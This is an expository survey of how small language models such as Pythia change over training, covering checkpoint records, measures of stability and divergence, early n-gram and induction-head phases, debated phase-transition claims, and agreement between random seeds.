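# Phases of training dynamics in small language models

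## Training runs, checkpoints and the meanings of stability

A language model's training dynamics are the changes it goes through during training. For a long time few outsiders could study them, because developers tended to publish only the final model. Since 2023 researchers have had public records of whole training runs, many for small models with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. These records suggest that training roughly follows a sequence, with rapid change early on and then a longer, steadier period. In some runs there is also a later period in which the model gets worse or separately trained copies of it remain different from one another. How much of this sequence is real depends a good deal on what researchers measure. "Stability" and "divergence" each have several meanings in this literature, and a run can be stable in one sense while changing quickly in another.

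### How a training run works

Given a stretch of text, a language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 tokens. During training, the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, averaged over many positions. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An untrained model starts at about 10.8 nats, which is the loss from spreading the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens.

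What changes during training is the model's parameters, the numbers in its weight matrices and biases. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss on it, works out in which direction each parameter would have to move to lower that loss, and shifts all of them slightly. One such update is a step. The learning rate scales the size of the shift, and developers rarely hold it constant. They usually raise it from near zero over the first steps (the warm-up), since large updates to a network with random parameters can ruin a run, and then lower it along half a cosine wave. If the warm-up ends at step w and the run at step T, the rate at a later step t is

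rate(t) = min + ½ (max − min) (1 + cos(π (t − w) / (T − w))).

The starting values of the parameters and the way the text is grouped into batches are random in a training run. A seed is the number from which the computer generates these random choices. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at a given step. Researchers can load it later and test it as if training had stopped there.

### Pythia and PolyPythias

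Most of the evidence on training phases in small models comes from one family, Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released for the study of training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each version, every size processed the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes at the same step do not come from the data. EleutherAI later added models of 14 and 31 million parameters at the request of interpretability researchers.

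Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and each run lasts 143,000 steps:

1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens per step

2,097,152 × 143,000 = 299,892,736,000 tokens per run

Step 1,000 therefore falls at 2.1 billion tokens and step 10,000 at 21 billion. Biderman and colleagues point out that this batch is four to eight times the usual size for models below a billion parameters. Because step 1,000 in another model family may represent much less text, tokens are a safer unit for comparing families. Step labels can also mislead within Pythia. An early version, still available as v0, used batches of four million tokens at three model sizes, and EleutherAI doubled the step labels for those sizes to match the other models. The v0 checkpoint labeled 1,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model is therefore actually step 500.

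The models differ in learning rate and in how their parameters are distributed, as well as in size. The peak learning rate is 0.001 for the three smallest models, 0.0006 at 160M, 0.0003 at 410M and 0.00012 at 12 billion, according to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*. In every case the rate decays to a tenth of its peak. With a warm-up ending near step 2,000, the cosine formula puts the rate at 99% of the peak at step 10,000, about 55% halfway through the run and 29% at step 100,000. The 14M model has 14.07 million parameters, according to the same card, but only 1.19 million of them lie outside the two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores for tokens. At 410M, about three quarters of the parameters lie outside those matrices.

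EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each run: one before training, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Researchers mostly plot them on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width, so early training fills much more of the plot than it would on a linear axis.

| Steps | Tokens by the end | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis | Checkpoints |
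|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% | 58% | 10 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 21 billion | 6.3% | 19% | 9 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 210 billion | 63% | 19% | 90 |
| 100,000 to 143,000 | 300 billion | 30% | 3% | 44 |

(Each row counts the checkpoint at its first step but not the one at its last, except for the final row, which counts both. Step 0 has no place on a logarithmic axis.)

On a logarithmic plot, a phase that runs from step 1,000 to step 10,000 looks as long as one from 10,000 to 100,000, but on a linear plot it takes up only a narrow band at the left edge. The logarithmic plot suits early, rapid changes, but it compresses the last 43,000 steps, nearly a third of the computation, into a space that readers can easily overlook. A claim that a model "changes early" or "declines late" should therefore include step numbers.

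The table also shows that only nine checkpoints cover the steps from 1,000 up to 10,000, where much of the interesting change happens. For this reason, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* trained a fresh 160M model for 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. On a test that asks which of two people named in a sentence is the indirect object, the model temporarily does worse than chance, and checkpoints every 1,000 steps are too coarse to resolve this period. The denser checkpoints showed that the low point was at step 2,850.

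A single training run cannot show whether a change is typical of the model or due to the random seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, therefore added nine seeds at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). With the original models, that makes ten runs per size and fifty in all. The original run is called "seed 0", although its seed was 1234, the training software's default. Changing the seed changes both the starting parameters and the batches. *PolyPythias* uses the term "batch composition" instead of "data order" because the software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences themselves differ between seeds, as well as their order. To separate the effects of data and starting weights, EleutherAI also released six more 160M runs, listed on a *PolyPythias* model card. Three vary only the data, and three vary only the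 starting weights.

Other model families with several seeds exist, but they are more limited. Van der Wal and colleagues list 25 seeds of BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words, with intermediate checkpoints for only five of them; ten runs of GPT-2 at two sizes, with 600 checkpoints each; and ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose 21 checkpoints are not available outside the project. To save computation, they tested their own models' answers at only some of the released checkpoints, using the early ones up to step 1,000, then step 3,000 and every 10,000 steps after that. They tested nothing between steps 3,000 and 13,000, so a turning point that they place "around step 10,000" on these tests has a wide margin of error.

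### A correction to the data

The ten runs at each size should differ only in their seed, but at the two smallest sizes, 14M and 31M, one run also differs in its training data. Van der Wal and colleagues wrote that they used the standard Pile throughout, and the project's own documentation, in a copy that ecosyste.ms took in March 2025, called the ten models "otherwise identical". However, the 14M model that long served as seed 0 was trained on deduplicated text. EleutherAI now distributes it as Pythia-14M-deduped, and the model card lists the deduplicated Pile as its training data. The model list in EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection confirms the same difference at 31M. It places a deduplicated model before seeds 1 to 9 at both 14M and 31M, but a standard model before them at 70M, 160M and 410M.

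The independent website Pythia Paths dates the renaming to late February 2026 and traces the archived seed-0 evaluations at both sizes to files that now belong to the deduplicated models. According to the site, standard-Pile models have since taken the old names. That conflicts with EleutherAI's card, which rules out a standard 14M version. The conflict affects what a researcher can download today, but not what the earlier seed 0 was.

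Van der Wal and colleagues measure agreement between seeds by comparing each run with seed 0. At 14M and 31M, seed 0 was trained on the deduplicated Pile and the other nine seeds on the standard Pile, so all nine comparisons share this mismatch and taking their median does not remove it. The deduplicated Pile holds about 207 billion tokens, so seed 0 began a second pass through its text near step 99,000, whereas the other runs ended before completing one pass through the standard Pile. Biderman and colleagues found that deduplication brought no clear gain in performance, which gives some reassurance about the accuracy curves but less about agreement, since two equally accurate models can still answer differently. The problem does not affect measures that compare a run only with itself, or any comparisons at 70M, 160M and 410M.

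Another label in the suite is also doubtful. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes one researcher's attempt to repeat part of the original training, and concludes that the "deduplicated" 2.8-billion-parameter model probably learned from the standard Pile. The researcher restarted training from the published step-0 weights on each version of the text and compared the results with the published checkpoints. Training on the standard text gave the closer match every time, though by a tiny margin, while a 70M control matched better on deduplicated text, as expected. The researcher also found that some files for the standard 2.8-billion model held the same parameters at every step, which would have made the run falsely appear perfectly stable to anyone studying training dynamics from them. EleutherAI was repairing the files when the account appeared.

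### Three measures

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, expresses how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that one checkpoint gives three candidate tokens the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and another gives them (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The three terms of the sum are 0.2355, −0.0811 and −0.0693, so the KL divergence is about 0.085 nats. Both checkpoints favour the same token, so a test that records only the top choice would show no change. The top choice can also change when the distributions barely differ. Between (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the first example gives 0.092 nats, so a published figure means little unless the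 paper states which distribution came first.

For answers to multiple-choice questions researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if each chose every option at its usual rate, regardless of the question. With four options, two models that each spread their answers evenly would agree 25% of the time by chance. If they agree on 62.5% of the questions, κ is (0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.5. The correction is largest when both models favor the same option. If each picks A 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly, chance agreement is 81%, and an observed agreement of 85% gives a κ of only about 0.2. κ doesn't measure correctness, so two models can agree perfectly while making the same mistakes.

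Effective rank applies to a matrix, either a matrix of weights or a table of representations, the vectors that a layer computes for tokens in context. Any matrix has a spectrum of singular values, which give its strength along each of a set of independent directions. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equal shares give an effective rank of exactly 4, and a single share of 1 gives an effective rank of 1. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94 nats and an effective rank of about 2.6, although the ordinary rank, which counts every direction with a nonzero value, is still 4. Effective ranks are comparable only if the singular values were normalised in the same way. Squaring the singular values in this example before normalising them would give an effective rank of about 1.3.

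### What "stable" and "divergence" can mean

Van der Wal and colleagues define stability as the change in some metric, such as the loss, when the seed changes, and they measure it by the standard deviation across runs. This is stability between runs at a fixed step. Similar average scores can still hide differences between runs, because two models that each answer 60% of the questions correctly might both be right on as few as 20% of them. Inter-seed agreement, the kappa between the answers of one seed and those of seed 0 at the same step, is the stricter test.

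Within one run, "stable" may mean that successive checkpoints barely differ. Van der Wal and colleagues test this by training a probe on each checkpoint and measuring the angle between one probe and the next. A probe is a small classifier that reads a linguistic property, such as part of speech, from the model's representations. Small angles mean that the information sits in nearly the same place. The size of the change between checkpoints depends on how far apart they are and on the learning rate, because smaller updates move the parameters less whether or not the model has anything left to learn. They observe that the angles roughly follow the learning-rate schedule, with a peak near step 2,000, at the end of the warm-up.

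A run may change only a little between checkpoints, but always in the same direction, and finish far from where it was halfway through. Closeness to the final checkpoint is therefore a separate property from small changes between checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues use "self-consistency" for the kappa between a checkpoint's answers and those of the last checkpoint of the same run. It is 1 at the end by construction, and every checkpoint is compared with the last one even if the model was better earlier.

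Stability can also mean steady performance, where the curve of accuracy or loss is flat. This is the weakest evidence that a model has stopped changing, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

"Divergence" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that runs with different seeds move apart, which shows up as falling inter-seed agreement or a growing KL divergence between their predictions. It can also mean that a model moves away from its own earlier behaviour, which is not bad in itself, since every model that learns does this. Some writers use it to mean falling performance. Engineers say that a run diverges when its loss blows up, and the nearest case in PolyPythias is a pair of 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, whose loss spikes suddenly and whose accuracy drops sharply. KL divergence does not imply any of these, because it measures only how much two distributions differ, whatever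 the cause.

The sequence of early change, stable middle and late divergence uses a different sense of stability at each stage. The early stage is identified by differences between successive checkpoints and by rising performance. In PolyPythias, most measures leave their random starting level around step 1,000, and the linguistic information that probes can extract approaches its final level by about step 10,000.

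The middle phase looks stable in that this information then holds roughly level in the larger models, successive checkpoints grow more alike, and agreement between seeds stops changing much. Self-consistency, or closeness to the final checkpoint, does not support a stable middle, because it rises until the end of the run, which means the models' answers are still changing. Van der Wal and colleagues call the steps from 10,000 to 100,000 a "critical" learning phase, which seems to contradict a stable middle, and the continued rise in self-consistency partly supports their description.

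"Late divergence" is the least precise of the three labels. Its strongest support is the drop in performance that van der Wal and colleagues saw between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M. On a linear axis, that range starts only 7% of the way through the run. If the label means that seeds diverge late, it fits PolyPythias badly, because the seeds' answers have already diverged by about step 10,000 and don't converge again.

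## The early period: from word frequencies to context

A small model's predictions change most in the first few thousand training steps, and they change in much the same order in every model that researchers have examined closely. An untrained model treats all tokens as about equally likely. Within a few hundred steps, it has learned how common each word is and predicts the common ones regardless of context. Its predictions then come to depend on the previous word, then on the previous few words, and eventually on text much further back. This order is well established, but it is much less clear whether any of these changes is sudden enough to count as a phase transition, the term several recent papers use.

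### One sentence through the stages

A good model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because the subject is "keys". At step 0, a model assigns "are" a probability of about 0.002%, roughly the same as it assigns an unrelated word like "liqueur".

A model first learns how often each word occurs, which linguists call its unigram probability. At this stage, it predicts "the", a comma and a full stop as the most likely continuations of any text. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) traces this knowledge to a single direction inside the model. In Pythia, this direction is absent before training and appears within a few thousand steps.

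Short sequences come next. An n-gram model, a much older and simpler kind of language model, predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it by counting sequences in a text. For a bigram model, where n is 2,

P(are | cabinet) = count("cabinet are") / count("cabinet").

If "cabinet" occurs 10,000 times in the text, followed by "is" 400 times and "are" 20 times, a bigram model gives "is" a probability of 4% and "are" 0.2%. It therefore favours the wrong verb after "the keys to the cabinet". A trigram model uses only "the cabinet" and a 4-gram model uses "to the cabinet", which doesn't help because neither includes "keys". A 5-gram model's context does include "keys", but this helps only if the text contains the exact phrase "keys to the cabinet". Adding an adjective before "cabinet" would push "keys" out of the 5-gram model's context too, so a model needs some way of using longer context to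 handle such cases.

Real models pass through a similar phase. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Read Out* that at step 1,000 Pythia-1B still gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

Older work had already shown this order. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five copies of a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters and saved 222 checkpoints of each. Given the opening "This is", a model at step 0 produced unrelated words. At step 100 it produced a row of commas, and 99.8% of the tokens the models generated at that stage were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000 the models were producing stock phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". At step 10,000 the model continued the opening with "a great way to make a difference in your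 life". The sampling method strongly favoured likely tokens, which exaggerates the repetition but does not change the order of events.

Chang and colleagues' training steps are small, at about 33,000 tokens each, so their step 1,000 represents as much text as step 16 in Pythia. They also compared the models' probabilities with those of n-gram models. The models matched unigram probabilities most closely near step 1,000, then 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram probabilities in that order. Similarity between the five runs rose and fell during this progression. Curves for individual tokens were far less smooth than the average loss, and many had sudden rises and drops that recurred across runs. In the median case, a token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were.

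*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) extends the ordering well past five words. For each token, it finds the shortest context that recovers 90% of the model's full-context performance. On average, the model learns tokens that need longer contexts later, and the trend continues to contexts of more than 256 tokens.

Early training may also cause lasting errors. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) proposes that OPT, another model family, behaves approximately like a bigram model early in training. If bigram counts strongly favor an ungrammatical sentence during that stage, the model may keep the wrong expectation for the rest of training. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why some grammatical errors persist.

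### Three predictors and three phases

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested the sequence far more widely, on 1,418 combinations of model, seed and checkpoint. They used the Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the extra PolyPythias seeds, and existing GPT-2 models of two sizes trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also trained 18 small models on OpenWebText, six each with the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV designs, the last two of which are not transformers. The three designs received the same text at the same steps, for about 2.1 billion tokens.

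The test material was a set of English words in natural sentences, with 77,999 words for fitting and 39,474 for checking the fit. Each word is a single token for every model and stands fifth or later in its sentence. None of the sentences occurs in the models' training data, so a model cannot do well by having memorised them. For every checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues fitted the regression

log p(word) = b₀ + b₁ · log unigram probability + b₂ · log 5-gram probability + b₃ · similarity + error,

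where p(word) is the probability that the language model gives the word. When a five-word sequence is missing from the training text, the 5-gram estimate falls back on a shorter one. Similarity is the cosine between a vector for the word's meaning and the average of such vectors for the words before it. All the variables are standardised, so the coefficients are comparable.

In the first phase, the coefficient for word frequency rises steeply from about zero to its peak. The coefficient for similarity in meaning also rises, while the 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero. In the second phase, the frequency coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply. In the third phase, all the coefficients begin to level off. The pattern holds in every model in the study, and it hardly changes if the n-gram counts come from a different corpus than the model's own.

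The three predictors explain the most variance in the models' log-probabilities at the peak of the first phase, between 86% and 98% depending on the model. These high figures mainly reflect how completely word frequency dominates an early model. Before about step 32, and for somewhat longer in the two smallest models, the predictors explain less than half of the variance. After the peak, the fit drops, then levels off in models below about half a billion parameters. It falls furthest in the largest models, though never below 50%. The largest models start doing better on standard benchmarks while the fit is falling, which suggests that they are by then using information that none of the three predictors captures. Even a close fit doesn't mean that a model ranks words as an n-gram model would.

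Smaller models end up about as well correlated with 5-grams as larger ones, but they stay closer to plain word frequency. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that this is because smaller models have limited capacity.

Model size has a less consistent effect on timing. Larger Pythia models generally enter each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the order is reversed in the two GPT-2 sizes. The phases also do not begin after a fixed number of tokens. The OpenWebText models process about half a million tokens per step, a quarter of Pythia's figure, so they would need four times as many steps as Pythia to reach the same token count. They generally enter the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, and so on less than a quarter of the text. A fixed number of steps fits better, but still not well. The families also differ in data and learning rate, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these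 differences.

### Induction heads

N-gram statistics come from the training data. A model also needs to use patterns in its current input, and the best-studied mechanism for this is the induction head, a type of attention head. Attention heads are components that let the model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a story has mentioned "Ada Quill" once, the head raises the probability of "Quill" the next time "Ada" appears, even if the pair never occurred in training.

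To measure when induction heads form, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, fed models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that goes to the correct earlier token. In all seven Pythia models they tested, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000. The scores rose sharply and then levelled off. The timing is approximate because they looked at only eight checkpoints across the run.

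Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tried to predict the date from the training settings. They fitted three straight segments to each model's score over time (flat, rising, flat) and took the first bend as the onset. Across 35 models, including six from Pythia, the onset followed

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

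where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in a sequence. Adding model size to the formula made no difference. With Pythia's settings of 1,024 and 2,048, it gives about step 390. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's date, because one marks the start of the rise and the other a checkpoint where the scores are already high. All six Pythia models share the same settings, though, so they test the formula at only one point.

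With both settings halved, the formula gives about 780 steps but only half as many tokens. It implies that neither steps nor tokens alone determine when the change happens, since larger batches need fewer steps but more text. The OpenWebText models of Michaelov and colleagues have these halved settings, but they entered the n-gram phases in fewer steps than Pythia. Aoyama and colleagues hoped that their formula might extend to other early changes, but on this evidence it does not extend to the n-gram phases.

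Yin and Steinhardt disabled different attention heads and found that models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt depends mostly on heads that store a compact description of the task. Induction heads had previously seemed to explain this ability. Many of the heads that store these descriptions begin as induction heads, so the early formation of induction heads may still matter for what comes later.

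### What a phase transition would require

The idea of phase transitions in this field comes largely from work on induction heads. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that small models go through a "phase transition" in which these heads appear, the models suddenly get better at using context, and the loss curve has a visible bump. Many writers now use the term loosely. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies it to any qualitative shift, whether or not it is discontinuous, and the early period clearly includes shifts of that kind.

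The physical sense is stricter. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the physicist Paul Ehrenfest's classification, in which a transition is first-order if the first derivative of the system's free energy jumps. Researchers can't read free energy directly from a series of checkpoints, so they have to look for other signs. Two phases may exist side by side, as ice and water do at 0 °C. The system may stay in its old phase past the transition point, so that where it switches depends on the direction of approach (hysteresis). The change should also sharpen as the system grows, and become a true discontinuity only in the limit of infinite size.

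A steep change in a token's probability is weak evidence on its own that the model changed abruptly. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the difference d between their scores rises at a steady rate from −4 to 4. The probability of the second token is 1 / (1 + e^−d), so it rises from 1.8% to 98.2%, and it goes from 25% to 75% in just over a quarter of the time. If a test records only the top choice, its result changes at a single step. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* reports this pattern in a 360-million-parameter model during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). Some tokens' probabilities jumped and others drifted, but both moved smoothly across the same scale.

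Induction heads come closest to passing a strict test. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, worked out what two coexisting phases would do to the losses on different tokens. If the parameters lie in phase U with probability π and in phase V otherwise, the covariance between the losses on tokens i and j gains an extra term,

π (1 − π) (μᵢᵁ − μᵢⱽ) (μⱼᵁ − μⱼⱽ),

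where μ is a token's average loss in each phase. The term is zero before and after the transition and largest when π is one half, so the covariance may spike midway. The public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart to check, so Lee and colleagues retrained the 14M model and saved it every 100 steps. For tokens in repeated sequences, the measure built on this covariance rose suddenly, peaked and settled, just after the induction scores began to climb. For other tokens it barely moved.

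A first-order transition would produce that pattern, but so could a smooth change. Tokens that depend on the same skill will all respond to the same small shifts in the parameters, and will respond most when the skill is half formed. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave induction patterns four times their usual weight for 500 steps at a time in a three-million-parameter model. The extra weight made the heads form earlier when applied after step 4,000, but delayed or prevented them when applied very early. Without it, the heads formed gradually. Aoyama and colleagues also found that the rise in the scores becomes steadily flatter as the training text contains fewer repeated word pairs, so its steepness depends partly on the data. A stronger case for a first-order transition would need parameter samples that fall into two separate groups midway through the change, and a rise that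 gets sharper in larger models.

### Claims of an abrupt early change

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) makes the most explicit claim of a phase transition in this period. Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, with five seeds, and sampled text from it throughout training. Around steps 230 to 250, several statistics of the sampled text changed together while the loss fell smoothly. The variety of misspelled words peaked, and the average length of correct words began a jump from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The paper uses "steps" and "epochs" interchangeably, so it is uncertain how much text the model had processed by then.

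Hong and Hong's main evidence is the index of dispersion. They cut the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. A value of 1 indicates random, independent events, and lower values indicate regularity. The index for correct words fell from about 1 to well below 1, while the index for incorrect words did the opposite. Hong and Hong treat this swap as a sign of reorganisation. But if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, the variance is 21p(1 − p) and the mean is 21p, so the index is 1 − p for correct words and, by the same reasoning, p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. The swap would therefore occur in any model whose spelling improves, however gradually. This calculation does not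 explain a brief reversal that they also report in the middle of the change.

The vocabulary of correct words grows fastest between steps 250 and 400, a broad stretch of a 600-step run. Hong and Hong have not yet tested whether the change follows the scaling laws of a critical point as models grow, or whether it shows hysteresis or mixed phases, but they list both tests as future work. Measuring the model's probabilities directly would also help, because sampling can turn a small change in probability into a different word.

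In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) compute two numbers from a model's internal representations of each of 96 documents, at each layer. The first is the distance between the document's average representation and that of the other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The second is roughly the number of directions that spread covers. It is related to effective rank, which has its own collapse early in training. Plotted against each other, the two numbers trace a path through the layers. In eight trained models from five families, the paths all ended in the same small region, which Song and colleagues call the working phase. In 156 networks with random weights, the paths mostly drifted off to either side.

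They then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. The share of deep-layer states in the working phase rose from almost zero at step 256 to a large majority at step 512. Over the same interval, "inertia", which measures how far a path's movement at one layer carries over to the next, fell abruptly to about zero. The rate at which neighbouring paths draw together turned positive without a jump.

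Steps 256 and 512 are neighbouring checkpoints in the public record, with 537 million tokens between them, so these data can't distinguish a jump from a steady change over 256 steps. The share is also the fraction of points inside a boundary, so it can go from zero to nearly one even if every point moves smoothly across. Song and colleagues show that the drop in inertia matches a mixture of two phases in proportion to that share. This would be good evidence of coexistence if there were checkpoints with an even mixture. To establish a transition, they would need to save the model more often between those two steps and show that the documents split into two groups instead of crossing the boundary together. They would also need to find a narrower change in larger models, since these results come from one model and one run.

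A third result puts the change at the same stage of training. He and colleagues studied the unembedding matrix in Pythia models of 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Its main directions moved most either between steps 128 and 256 or between steps 256 and 512. A finer analysis that tracked thousands of features in the matrix found the widest reorganisation slightly later, from step 512 to about step 1,600. He and colleagues do not call this a phase transition. The gaps between checkpoints double in length, so the largest movement may not be the fastest, and the learning rate is still warming up. When they raised the learning rate of this matrix alone sixteenfold in their own small models, the typical peak of its features moved from step 128 to step 32. Evidence for a transition would have to show a jump in movement per step that remains after correcting for the learning rate.

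The results of He and colleagues affect how other studies should date abrupt changes in behaviour. By step 512, a probe could tell from Pythia-6.9B's representations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy, but the model itself still chose between verbs at chance. When they decoded Pythia-1B's representations from step 256 with the unembedding matrix from step 1,000, the loss fell by 1.5 nats. A sudden improvement in a model's output can therefore come partly from changes in the unembedding matrix that make use of information already present in earlier layers.

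### Slower turning points

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tracked how six sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, learn word forms. For instance, they compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." after "I love". Averaged over many such pairs, learning takes off by about 100 million tokens (step 48) and levels off between 1 and 10 billion (steps 480 to 4,800). By then the models give the correct form about 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one. Word representations start moving towards their final position only after step 480 and level off after about step 48,000, but this measure is bound to rise late because it compares them with the representations at the end of the run.

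| Change in Pythia | Steps | Tokens | Last step ÷ first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main directions of the unembedding matrix move most | 128–256 or 256–512 | 0.27–0.54 or 0.54–1.07 billion | 2 |
| Deep-layer states enter the working phase | 256–512 | 0.54–1.07 billion | 2 |
| Induction scores rise | about 390–1,000 | 0.8–2.1 billion | 2.6 |
| Features of the unembedding matrix reorganise | 512–1,600 | 1.1–3.4 billion | 3 |
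| Correct word forms pull ahead | about 48 to 480–4,800 | 0.1 to 1–10 billion | 10–100 |

The changes overlap, but learning word forms takes far longer than the rest. The two narrowest changes are as narrow as the early checkpoints can resolve, and on a linear axis they would look like jumps even if they were smooth.

The average would rise gradually even if the model learned each word form in a single jump, as long as the jumps came at different times. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with sudden drops in loss for single tokens underneath a smooth overall loss. The first turning point is also hard to interpret, because at step 48 most models are still learning word frequencies, and some of the rise may reflect common words and full stops. The morphology results would support a phase transition only if the separate curves jumped at the same step and the checkpoints were close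 enough together to show it. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues describe three periods of learning and do not claim a phase transition.

Models may learn some kinds of knowledge more abruptly than others. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports both patterns within one run. Probes for features that depend on a single word, such as an adjective that makes a sentence positive or negative, improved abruptly, while probes for syntax and for meanings spread over several words improved gradually. The paper suggests that a model can learn single-word features from local word statistics as soon as it has enough examples. Numbers don't fit this explanation easily, because *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models learn to represent them from nearby words, yet the representations improved smoothly from the start of training.

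## Agreement between runs with different random seeds

Two models can learn the same kinds of pattern in the same order and still make different predictions. Copies of a small Pythia model that differ only in their random seed become very similar in the first few hundred steps, while they learn word frequencies, then diverge once they start to use context. Copies of larger models slowly become more similar after that, but copies of the smallest do not, and at the end of training they differ about as much as they did before it began.

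### Measuring the distance between seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' whole next-token distributions. For a context c, they define convergence as

conv(c) = −E[KL(p_θ(· | c) ‖ p_θ′(· | c))],

where θ and θ′ are the parameters of two models with different seeds, and E is the average over such pairs. Averaging again over many contexts gives one figure for each model size and step. Because of the minus sign, a higher figure means more similar models, and the maximum, zero, means identical ones. The correct next token does not enter the formula, so models that are all wrong in the same way count as fully converged.

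They used the five PolyPythias sizes, from 14M to 410M, and seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The checkpoints were taken at step 0 and then at steps that roughly double from 1 to 128,000. The text was 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set. Leaving out seed 0 turned out to be useful, because at 14M and 31M that run had different training data from the rest. But the selection includes seed 3 at 410M, which is one of the two runs with loss spikes and is in four of the ten pairs at that size.

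### Four phases

The distance between seeds hardly changes until about step 16, probably because the learning rate is still only around 1% of its peak. Fehlauer and colleagues call this period the uniform phase because the starting parameters make every model spread its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary.

Between steps 16 and 256, models trained with different seeds converge sharply. They are learning word frequencies during these steps, and these are nearly the same in any large sample of the Pile. By step 256 each model has processed 537 million tokens, so it matters little which documents came first.

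The runs then diverge sharply from step 256 to about step 2,000, as their predictions move away from plain word frequencies. A model can use context in many ways, and the runs evidently don't learn these in the same order or to the same degree.

From about step 2,000 the runs slowly reconverge, at least in the larger models. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 4,000, so the turning point could lie anywhere between them. Fehlauer and colleagues find that the models also get better at using distant context around this time. They measure this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text from the previous 400 tokens than from the previous 50. They suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. The timing supports this only weakly, because induction scores in Pythia rise between about steps 390 and 1,000, while the runs are still moving apart, and the learning-rate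 warm-up also ends near step 2,000.

The first three phases all fall within the learning-rate warm-up, and Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may distort the pattern. The warm-up cannot fully explain the pattern, though, because the three smallest models have the same learning rates but differ in how closely their runs agree across seeds.

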